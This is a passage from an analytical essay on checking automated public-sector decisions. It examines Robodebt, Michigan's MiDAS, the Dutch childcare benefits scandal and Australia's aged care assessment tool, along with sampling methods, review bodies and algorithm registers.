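Recording both answers also shows the city when the score changed the official's decision. If she first decides to grant the allowance and then refuses it after seeing a score of 0.41, the city can have a colleague examine the case afresh. After a few hundred such cases, it would know whether the score usually improves her decisions.

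### Planted errors and flagged uncertainty

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. The city could similarly insert wrong refusals among officials' real cases, provided it removed them before any letters went out. This would measure *d* in ordinary working conditions, which laboratory experiments can't do. Officials who know about the tests may also look more carefully. The city should also include cases where the output is known to be correct. If it rewarded officials only for finding errors, they would learn to override too much.

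Planting mistakes, like an experiment with old files, would test how well officials check facts but not how well they judge hardship. It would also cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

The system could also show a confidence score for each case, so that an official could spend ten minutes on a case with a low score and one minute on a case with a high score. This works only if the scores are accurate, because a mistake with a high score will get less attention than before. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence scores failed to improve accuracy when people and the model made similar mistakes.

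A specific warning, such as "The register shows two overtime payments on the same day", is probably more useful than "confidence 62%" because it shows the official what to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that supports this. Explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring word-for-word citations from the rules for the same reason, and are studying whether these improve caseworkers' accuracy.

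### Reviewing only some cases

The formula suggests that officials should concentrate on groups of cases with a high error rate. Suppose the city reviews only the 5,000 of its 100,000 decisions where the tenant has objected or the software has found a discrepancy. If these contain 1,200 of the 2,000 errors, their error rate is 24%. Officials who correct half of the errors and spoil 1% of the correct outputs will remove 600 errors and add 38. The total falls from 2,000 to 1,438, compared with 1,980 when officials reviewed everything. They also have 20 times as long for each case, which should help them catch more than half of the errors.

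This leaves 800 errors in the cases nobody reviews. Tenants object only to mistakes they know about, and discrepancy checks reveal only those the designers foresaw. The city would need to review a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate how many errors both had missed.

It is also uncertain how well software can pick out the cases that need review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags food assistance cases for human review before payment. The simulated savings were promising, but the study does not establish whether AI can identify errors reliably enough to achieve them. It also warns that wrong flags could slow approvals and lead offices to demand more documents from applicants. The formula does not count such a delay as an error, because the family eventually gets the right amount, even if it waits three weeks.

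## What happened where automated decisions lacked an effective check

Experiments measure how often officials catch a machine's errors, but they can't show what happens when one error is repeated across thousands of real cases. Most of the evidence on that comes from four schemes: Robodebt and the aged care assessment tool in Australia, an unemployment fraud system in Michigan, and childcare benefits in the Netherlands.

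### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. But Australian benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, so this method is accurate only for people with steady earnings.

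Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. She was entitled to every payment. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing, and calculate a debt.

Before Robodebt, an official who saw a mismatch between tax and benefit records investigated it and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt left this work to recipients, who got letters asking them to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the averaged figure stood. The government went from making about 20,000 such inquiries a year to starting about 20,000 a week at the height of the scheme.

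Several people identified the flaw long before the government acted on it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The government kept sending letters to everyone else and did not appeal, so the question never reached a higher court. That year Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on these debts, also wrote to the head of her department to object. The scheme collapsed only when Victoria Legal Aid took a test case to the Federal Court and the government conceded, in November 2019, that the debt was unlawful.

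In 2021, the judge who approved the first settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing such debts. The government refunded about A$750 million, paid A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

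### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system whose tasks included finding fraud, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and if the two differed, it could decide by itself that the claimant had lied. It applied rules that people had written, and one of them spread a person's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden her wages.

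Claimants had one chance to correct this. MiDAS put a questionnaire in their online accounts, which many no longer opened because they had found work and stopped claiming. The system recorded fraud if they failed to answer within ten days or chose certain answers, such as that they had needed the money. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

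Lawyers for claimants noticed the pattern. In 2015 several claimants and a trade union sued in federal court, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. It later reviewed its old decisions. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated fraud findings from MiDAS were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings that involved some human interaction. An earlier review of 22,427 of the fully automated findings had put the error rate at 93%.

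These figures come closest to comparing decisions made with and without an official in a working office. If both groups of cases had started out equally bad, the staff would have removed about half of the errors. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so staff may have received those with clearer evidence of fraud. "Some human interaction" could also mean anything from an interview to a click. The figures do show that a person's involvement did not guarantee a correct decision. Even with staff involved, the agency wrongly accused people of fraud in 44% of cases, which is a serious failure even though the computer alone did worse.

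The state repaid about US$21 million to people it had wrongly accused, and in 2022 it agreed to pay a further US$20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped to choose which parents to investigate, and officials then made the decisions. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later show that they paid the childcare provider, including their own share of the cost. For more than a decade, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit when there were small gaps in this evidence. A parent who could not document a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the full amount, which was often more than €10,000.

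From 2013 the authority scored applications for risk with a machine-learning system trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the system counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official examined the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high.

She was therefore poorly placed to check the score, but officials also did much of the damage without using the software. Their fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, including about 300 families at one agency in 2014. Officials also marked many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred those parents from paying in instalments.

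Officials believed the law required them to demand full repayment, and for years the courts agreed. The Council of State, the highest court in such cases, changed its interpretation of the law only in October 2019. Some people inside the authority objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, advised that it had treated the 300 families wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors disregarded the advice. A lawyer who represented many of the families, two persistent members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws made the scandal public.

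A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and owes each at least €30,000.

Ferrari Zumbini comments that the irrationality of the accusations showed only in the overall pattern. This is right about nationality, since no one could tell from a single file that an authority was picking out foreigners. It is less convincing about the repayments, since anyone who opened one file could see a family losing €10,000 over a missing receipt for €300. Officials did see this, and either thought it was lawful or could not persuade their superiors that it wasn't.

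### Australia's aged care tool

In Australia's aged care scheme, a trained assessor can spend up to three hours on a complex case and conclude that an older person needs more help than the software allows, but cannot change the result.

The scheme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025. It pays for help such as nursing, showering and cleaning so that older people can stay in their homes. The assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm converts them into a funding level, and another determines how urgent the case is. An official called an assessment delegate then issues the decision.

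A human therefore decides in a formal sense, but the rules made under the Aged Care Act fix the criteria for each level and allow only the level the algorithm produces. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, include talking points stating that the assessor must accept the result for ongoing home support. In German legal terms, the government turned an assessment of need into a bound decision.

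The ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the software a rules-based algorithm, which is only partly right. The department's papers describe three layers: what the person can do, how well their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. The rules spell out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that estimate a result from several factors at once. One official argued in an internal email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. Experts can generally scrutinise regression equations, but only if they can see them.

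An assessor can type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use these notes, according to officials' evidence at a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The notes help her write a support plan. If she records that a man's wife, who lifts him out of bed every morning, is waiting for back surgery, this cannot affect his funding unless one of the tool's fixed questions captures it.

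At the same hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the outcome. A department official answered that they check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. She described the delegate's decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represent the person. Checking these inputs matters because about 24% of assessments take place by phone. But it is only the first part of verification, and a delegate who notices that the result is wrong for the person still has to issue it.

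### How the override disappeared

In the developers' small 2022 trial of the tool, with actors playing older people, assessors could override the result. The government decided to remove that power in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance from the department had nevertheless promised an override.

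The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also had reason to be careful. In 2023 it collected 22,002 assessments in a live trial and asked a consultancy, Taylor Fry, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. The consultants mostly assumed that the system would at first operate alongside human funding decisions, and they called it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine anyone's funding. Their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also found that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, so there was little data on dementia from those weeks.

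On 31 October 2025, the day before the scheme began, the department told assessment organisations that assessors could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use an override to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. The software still let them enter an override with a reason, but the department planned to monitor how often they did so as part of managing the organisations' contracts. It promised a supportive approach, but an organisation that depends on a government contract would be unlikely to risk breaking the rules.

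Liao reports evidence to the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch, while the department cites the 22,000 assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 from 2024–25. Both accounts can be true, because the 2023 trial collected answers to the tool's questions and the later assessments helped the department adjust the algorithm. Neither set of assessments shows how the present algorithm performs when it alone sets the funding.

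### Complaints and reviews

Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of wrong results from the tool. Providers have an interest in higher funding levels because they receive the money, but the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which doesn't, also reported hundreds of complaints. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to account for how fast they were deteriorating.

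An older person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. By early June the department had finalised 606:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
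| Not accounted for | 65 |

The department changed 59% of the decisions that it either affirmed or changed on review. That is a poor record for the original decisions, but it is weak evidence about applicants who did not request a review, because people with the most obvious errors are the most likely to request one. If assessments continued at roughly the earlier rate of 200,000 a year, fewer than one person in a hundred requested a review. Publicity may explain some of the increase in requests.

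The reviews are also limited because a reviewer presumably has to apply the same rules as the delegate. She can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs, but she can't decide that the algorithm gives stairs too little weight. If so, most of the 132 changes reflect errors in the inputs, and the figures are almost no help in judging whether the algorithm itself is right, which is what the dispute is about.

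Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the algorithm combines 11 validated tests, each with its own error rate, and that no study shows how well the combined result predicts the services people need. It argues that the errors compound. They may, but random errors in different tests can also partly cancel out when a formula adds the scores together. The article also warns that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would. This is more serious, because errors that all run in one direction do not cancel out.

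### The Ombudsman's findings

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The country's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

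The Ombudsman's report appeared on 26 October. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

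Twenty days before the report came out, the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. Trying to do so would be a good test of the official's claim that the algorithm is not a black box.

After a year of operation, there is good evidence that the scheme has no adequate way to correct errors. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, and there is no reliable estimate of how many people have received a wrong one.

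### The Senate's vote and the case for consistency

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that they believe understates someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the authority used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a new assessment. To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

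Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the government offered a narrower change, which would let delegates refer a case to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, expected this to help a small number of people whose needs the tool does not neatly capture. Delegates could already return an assessment to the assessor if they found an error.

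The government's main defence is that human discretion had worked badly. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told senators that people with similar needs used to get very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in age and health could explain some of that gap, though hardly all of it. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

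This is a strong argument against going back to the old system. An algorithm gives two people with the same answers the same funding, which is fair if the answers cover everything that matters. But if the tool fails to detect rapid decline, the error affects every applicant who is declining rapidly.

Rae also claimed that the bill would cost about A$6–11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. The upper figure would be a quarter of the federal government's annual aged care budget of A$43.8 billion. It is also hard to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails only a small number of people. If so few people are affected, careful overrides would cost little. The cost could reach billions only if the tool underfunds many people or assessors override it when they shouldn't. Unjustified overrides are possible because the bill lets assessors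 correct results only upwards, and an assessor facing a worried family has little reason to refuse. Requiring written reasons and auditing assessors who override unusually often would address this more directly than a ban.

In *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care says the tool is one of several settings that ration care, whether or not they were meant to. She asked the government to allow overrides by 31 December 2026. She estimates that residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person a year and support at home about A$30,000, so giving someone too little funding at home may cost more overall. She also blames long waits and patients' contributions, so the algorithm is not the only cause. The long waits began before the ban on overrides. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

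As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot change a funding level. A parliamentary committee recommended in late November that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) points out that an override would not fix the scoring itself. The government expects its review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

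### Schemes that attract little attention

People know about these four schemes because they went wrong, so they can't show how often automation fails. Norway's state student loan fund decides most of its applications automatically and has caused no comparable scandal. Its conditions are favourable, because public registers already hold most of the facts (such as enrolment and income), the rules are fairly precise, and officials decide the cases that the software can't settle.

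In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined three automated schemes, covering parental benefit, individuals' income tax and learner permits for drivers. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient and their decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to prevent error and fraud and to follow up whether the decisions were right. The schemes appear to have worked acceptably, though this judgement rests more on an audit of procedures than on a measured error rate. Mistakes may also stay hidden because many would favour the applicant, and a parent who is paid two days' benefit too much, for example, has little reason to complain.

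An automated system at the Swedish employment service checked whether unemployed people had met the conditions for their benefits. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, reported in 2019 that 10–15% of the system's decisions had probably been wrong. Good registers and a competent administration, both of which Sweden has, are evidently not enough to prevent such errors.

A low rate of appeals would not show that a scheme works. Fewer than one in a hundred older Australians seems to have asked for a review, and most of the people MiDAS accused never appealed in time. To show that a scheme works, an authority would have to publish the results of a blind reassessment of sample cases.

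### Which failures an official would have caught

An official with the power to override would probably have caught many of the individual errors in Robodebt. The woman who worked from July to December had payslips to prove it, and one call to her employer would have confirmed it. An official would probably also have caught the errors affecting Michigan claimants who had not seen the questionnaire. In aged care, an assessor who meets a man with motor neurone disease has the information and training to know that he will need more help within weeks, and lacks only the power to override the automated decision.

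An official would have helped much less where the fault lay in a rule she was ordered to apply. Averaging someone's income by hand is as unlawful as having a computer do it. An official who is allowed to override the software's output is not necessarily allowed to depart from the department's policy. Dutch officials who reclaimed €10,000 over a missing receipt thought they were applying the law. Carney, Taylor and Palmen all saw what was wrong. Carney could correct the cases before him, but none of the three could make the institution change its rule.

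Officials who see only their own cases also cannot detect some faults, such as the use of nationality in the Netherlands. If the aged care algorithm sets most people's funding one level too low, an assessor who sees only its results may come to see that level as normal. An official checking Dutch applications one at a time could not tell that the risk score had sent her too many from foreign parents. Finding either fault requires someone outside the office with a reason to compare many cases.

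An effective check by officials would still have limited the damage, even if those officials shared the mistake. If it takes half an hour to examine one Robodebt discrepancy properly, examining 20,000 a week would take about 270 full-time staff. With the staff it had before, the government would have continued at roughly 20,000 a year, and would have wronged tens of thousands of people at most before the courts stopped it.

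Robodebt and MiDAS both applied simple rules, and lawyers could explain the error in one sentence once they knew that the systems averaged income. The Dutch risk model was learned from data, and outsiders needed years and an official investigation to establish how it had used nationality.

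## Which institutions can check automated decisions, and when

A check on automated decisions works only if whoever can see a fault can also correct it. Terry Carney could overturn the Robodebt decisions that came before his tribunal, but he could not stop the letters from going out. Sandra Palmen saw that the Dutch tax authority had wronged 300 families, but she had no power to compensate them. Timing affects both the ability to see a fault and the ability to correct it. Before a system goes live, an authority can drop it without having harmed anyone, but it has only test results to go on. Once the system is running, officials can measure its errors in real cases. After a decision, the person affected can supply facts that nobody else had, but may already have fallen behind on rent.

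### Who answers for the system before it starts

Before a Spanish administration automates decisions, Article 41 requires it to designate certain bodies, including, where appropriate, one that audits the system and its source code. This duty costs very little, and it gives judges, auditors and journalists somebody to question. But the article does not require the bodies to be separate, so one IT department could write the specifications, program the system and check the quality of its own work. The words "where appropriate" also let the administration decide that no audit is needed. Ten years after the law was passed, Spain's Supreme Court still gave weight in the BOSCO case to the lack of an independent authority that checks such programs.

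Australia involves its parliament more. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want a bill drafted, explains that a system may make decisions under legislation only if legislation expressly authorises it. The bill should also nominate a senior person, such as the minister or department head, whom the law will treat as having made each decision. Senate committees then examine whether the system would make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether it might fetter a discretion.

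The word "evaluative" in the guidance covers decisions that Germany's section 35a leaves open to automation. The guidance treats whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts as a matter of judgement, even if the law fixes what follows from the answer. A German authority could automate the equivalent decision once a statute authorised it. However, the Senate committees see only the bill, not the software. In aged care, an official has to accept the algorithm's result but formally makes each decision, so a rule about systems that decide by themselves may never apply.

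### Assessing the effects in advance

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes public bodies assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment has to cover

- the procedure in which the authority will use the system, for how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harm they may suffer
- how people will oversee it
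- what the authority will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The city would have to list families who care for a disabled child among the groups the hardship predictor affects. That could prompt the city to test the predictor separately on those families.

The city must then send its results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but it does not have to wait for approval or consult tenants. It may also rely on an assessment that the developer has made for a similar case. Article 27 therefore requires the city to write down its plan but lets the city judge whether the plan is good enough. Under Green's two-stage process, by contrast, an elected body could refuse permission. Model rules that the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, published in 2022 fall between the two. For high-risk systems, they require independent experts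 to examine the authority's report and allow the public to comment on it.

Authorities may also fail to publish their assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 303 automated tools in Canada, only 4% of which had a publicly available government assessment. That share is low for a country that has required published assessments for years, though it doesn't measure compliance because Canada's directive doesn't apply to every tool counted. In the EU, the duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties. It will not cover the city's income check or tax offices' risk filters.

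### How German tax offices divide the work

Germany's rules on tax assessment are probably the best existing model for checking a system while it runs. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess tax by computer alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated field of the return. The section also avoids the problem in *Pintarich* by treating the office as having made up its mind when the computer finishes processing.

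Section 88(5) allows tax offices to run returns through a risk filter, software that looks for entries an official should check, such as travel costs far above the previous year's. It sets four minimum conditions:

- Officials examine the returns that the filter flags.
- Officials fully examine a sufficient number of returns chosen at random.
- Officials can also pick out any return themselves for a full examination.
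- The administration regularly reviews whether the filter achieves its aims.

The randomly selected cases matter most for the quality of the filter, because they show officials what it misses. The power to pull a case lets officials act on information the software doesn't have, for example that a local employer has gone bankrupt and sent out faulty wage statements.

Other authorities use similar filters, but it isn't always clear that they have similar protection. Das and colleagues mention a Canadian machine-learning system that identifies unemployment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If the system wrongly includes a case, the person keeps receiving the wrong amount, and nobody finds out unless officials recalculate some of those cases anyway.

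The German rules also have weaknesses. The Code does not define a "sufficient" number of random examinations, and it requires offices to consider administrative economy, which is a reason to keep the number small. A tax office also has more interest in lost revenue than in people who pay too much. It could tune its filter to catch suspicious deductions and ignore returns in which someone forgot to claim a deduction. The random examinations could reveal this if officials record overpayments as well as underpayments.

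The Code also forbids publishing details of the filter if that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This secrecy makes sense, because if people knew that the filter ignored claims below €1,000, many would claim €990. But a tax office could publish the error rate found in the random examinations without revealing any threshold, and audit offices can inspect the details in confidence.

For several years after the rules took effect in 2017, officials still handled most income tax returns, so they had many chances to notice faults. As the automated share grows, tax offices will depend more on the random sample to find faults.

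### How many cases to decide again

Suppose the housing office picks 1,000 of its 100,000 automated decisions at random and has officials decide them again from the original files, without seeing what the system decided. They find 20 errors, or 2%. Chance affects which cases end up in the sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. For an error rate *p* in a sample of *n* cases, the usual 95% margin is

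1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 1,000, the margin is 0.0087, or about 0.9 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%, so the system probably made between 1,100 and 2,900 wrong decisions. To halve the margin, the city would need a sample four times as large. The total number of decisions hardly affects the margin, so a country that makes ten million decisions a year can estimate its error rate about as precisely from 1,000 cases as the city can.

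A small random sample is enough to detect a very high error rate. Of ten randomly chosen fraud findings that Michigan's computer made without a human, eight or nine would have been wrong on average, and a competent official could have checked all ten in a day or two.

Random samples are less useful for checking decisions about small groups. If 50 of 20,000 refusals go to families with a disabled child, a random sample of 1,000 refusals will include two or three of them on average, and has an 8% chance of including none. The city should therefore re-decide all 50, or at least a much larger share of them than of other cases. It also has good reason to sample refusals more heavily than approvals, because a wrong refusal does more harm.

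Officials who check the system's decisions will also make mistakes. If the system got 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and the officials go wrong in 1% of the cases it got right, they will count about ten correct decisions as errors, and the measured error rate will rise from 2% to about 3%. Another official should examine each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the machine.

This works well for the income check. In hardship cases, a disagreement doesn't prove that either side is wrong. The city could instead have two officials decide each case separately, then check whether the system disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other. Even if the system doesn't disagree more often, all three may be making the same mistake, as Dutch officials did when they believed the law required full repayment.

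Sampling is most useful if the city acts on what it finds. Suppose eight of the 20 errors come from overtime that the tax register counted twice. With good logs, the city can search all 100,000 decisions for the same error and correct the affected ones, including those of tenants who never complained. The city should also decide before sampling what error rate would make it suspend the system, because once the result is known, someone can always argue that 4% is acceptable.

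Correcting the housing decisions does not correct the register, which will go on supplying the wrong income to other offices. The ReNEUAL model rules address this kind of problem. The editors at ReNEUAL, a research network of European administrative lawyers, included Herwig Hofmann and Paul Craig, and they published the rules in 2014 as a proposed procedural code for the EU's own administration. Besides provisions on hearings, access to the file and reasons in individual cases, the rules have a separate part on the exchange of information between authorities, which calls for legislation to settle who is responsible for shared data and who supervises its use. The rules are not binding, and the editors did not have machine-learning systems in mind. But the rules cover the office that holds the wrong data, which the other mechanisms tend to overlook.

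### Review after a decision

Six kinds of institution can examine a decision after it has been issued. Their powers vary between countries, but the table shows the usual pattern.

| Institution | What it sees | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The case and any new evidence | Change the decision | Follows the authority's own policy |
| Tribunal | The case, with arguments from both sides | Often make a new decision | Hears only people who appeal |
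| Ombudsman | Complaints and the authority's files | Investigate and recommend | Cannot order anything |
| Audit office | The whole system, including its costs | Report to parliament | Examines few systems |
| Data protection authority | How the authority uses personal data | Order changes or stop the processing | Does not decide who is entitled to a benefit |
| Court | The decision and the law behind it | Annul decisions, sometimes a whole scheme | Slow and expensive |

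Internal review is cheap and quick, and it can be thorough. When a German taxpayer objects to an assessment, she pays no fee, and the tax office has to re-examine the whole matter, not just the point she raised. But the reviewer is a colleague of the people who run the system and has to apply the same instructions.

A tribunal is more independent, but its independence helps little if it can only send the case back to the machine. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney 2026), a policy paper by an independent member of Australia's parliament, makes this its main complaint about plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. In the system it describes, the appeal tribunal could only tell the agency to reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same tool. This would allow a wrong answer to be corrected, but not a faulty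 formula. If a tribunal had only this power in the housing case, the city would rerun the hardship predictor on the same file and get 0.41 again.

The Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that Australia's Parliament passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) in August 2026 that will make recipients rely on an automated process. In June, UTS (2026), a Sydney university, had criticised the bill as it then stood for removing the regular internal review of automated decisions by a more senior officer. If a legislature removes internal review and lets the tribunal order only that the process be run again, a person can challenge the formula only in court.

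An ombudsman can investigate a whole scheme without waiting for a lawsuit. But Australia's Ombudsman reported on the aged care tool only after it had been in use for nearly a year, and the government can reject the recommendations. *Implications and Challenges of AI for Parliamentary Ombuds Work in Canada* suggests involving oversight bodies earlier by having them review assessments of an AI system's fairness and effects on privacy. An ombudsman might then be reluctant, though, to criticise a system that the office had reviewed without objecting.

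Audit offices are independent of the authority and can usually demand its internal records. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six did not meet basic requirements. The problems included poor control over performance, possible bias and weak data security. The result is worrying, though the auditors did not choose the nine at random. Dutch public bodies use hundreds of such systems, so an audit office can examine only a small share of them.

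Data protection authorities have stronger powers. Under the GDPR they can order a public body to stop processing someone's data, which may stop the system. But they have often acted too late. In December 2021 the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data in the childcare benefits scheme. This was eight years after the tax authority began using the risk model and almost a year after the government resigned over the scandal. Such a fine also moves money from one public budget to another, and Germany exempts public authorities from data protection fines.

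Courts can provide the strongest check on automated decisions. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to find possible benefit fraud, violated the right to private life. The judges criticised the system because outsiders could not verify how it worked. Campaign groups had brought the case, so the court did not have to wait for someone who could prove that SyRI had harmed them personally. Many countries do not allow groups to sue in this way. Where only affected individuals can sue, a government can prevent a ruling on the scheme by conceding each case it expects to lose.

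Each of these bodies may also have less time per case than before. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Part of the increase may come from people who already had good grounds for complaint and can now use a language model to write it. But if authorities automate decisions and citizens automate appeals, reviewers will need either more staff or some automation, and automating the review would weaken the reason for having these bodies.

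### What public registers reveal

A register lists the systems that public bodies use. It changes no decision, but the other institutions can examine only systems they know about.

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% of the systems are meant for government staff to use in tasks such as searching documents and writing summaries. In 24% of the entries, officials did not specify what data the system uses.

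The entries give the most detail on what a system can do and how much time it should save. They seldom mention how staff learn to use it, how often it is wrong, or how free staff are to disagree with it. One border agency tool flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags. A lawyer whose client was flagged could find out that the tool exists, but not whether an officer had to act on its result.

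Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied what departments wrote, not what departments do, so they could have missed good staff training that a department didn't mention. Their conclusion also seems a little harsh, because visibility can help an auditor choose what to examine next.

The register's omissions are a bigger problem than its thin entries. It does not name Chinook, a widely criticized tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications. The immigration department has described Chinook as spreadsheet-based software without AI, so the department may have followed the register's definition correctly. In that case, the definition is too narrow. A register of AI systems would also have left out Robodebt, which averaged incomes by simple arithmetic.

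The United Kingdom's register has grown slowly. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, counts six records at its launch in 2022 and 23 by December 2024. By then, Public Law Project had found automated tools in 74 areas. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2025), a speaker complained that the standard behind the register requires neither human oversight nor an impact assessment. The private member's bill under debate (UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*) would have required impact assessments and logging, prohibited authorities from buying systems that nobody can scrutinise, and set up an independent service to resolve disputes.

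In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the public algorithm register. The auditors found the unregistered systems because organisations had to answer them, while registration was largely voluntary. A legal duty to register would help, especially if an authority could not rely on an unregistered system's decisions in court.

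### The Australian bill and the government's plan

Kate Chaney, the member of parliament behind the policy paper, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would combine many of these mechanisms in one law. It responds to two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which wanted a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks parliament, outlines its main parts:

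- The bill covers significant automated action by federal bodies. It regulates automation that other laws authorise and gives agencies no new power to automate.
- It prohibits unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, automating discretionary judgements.
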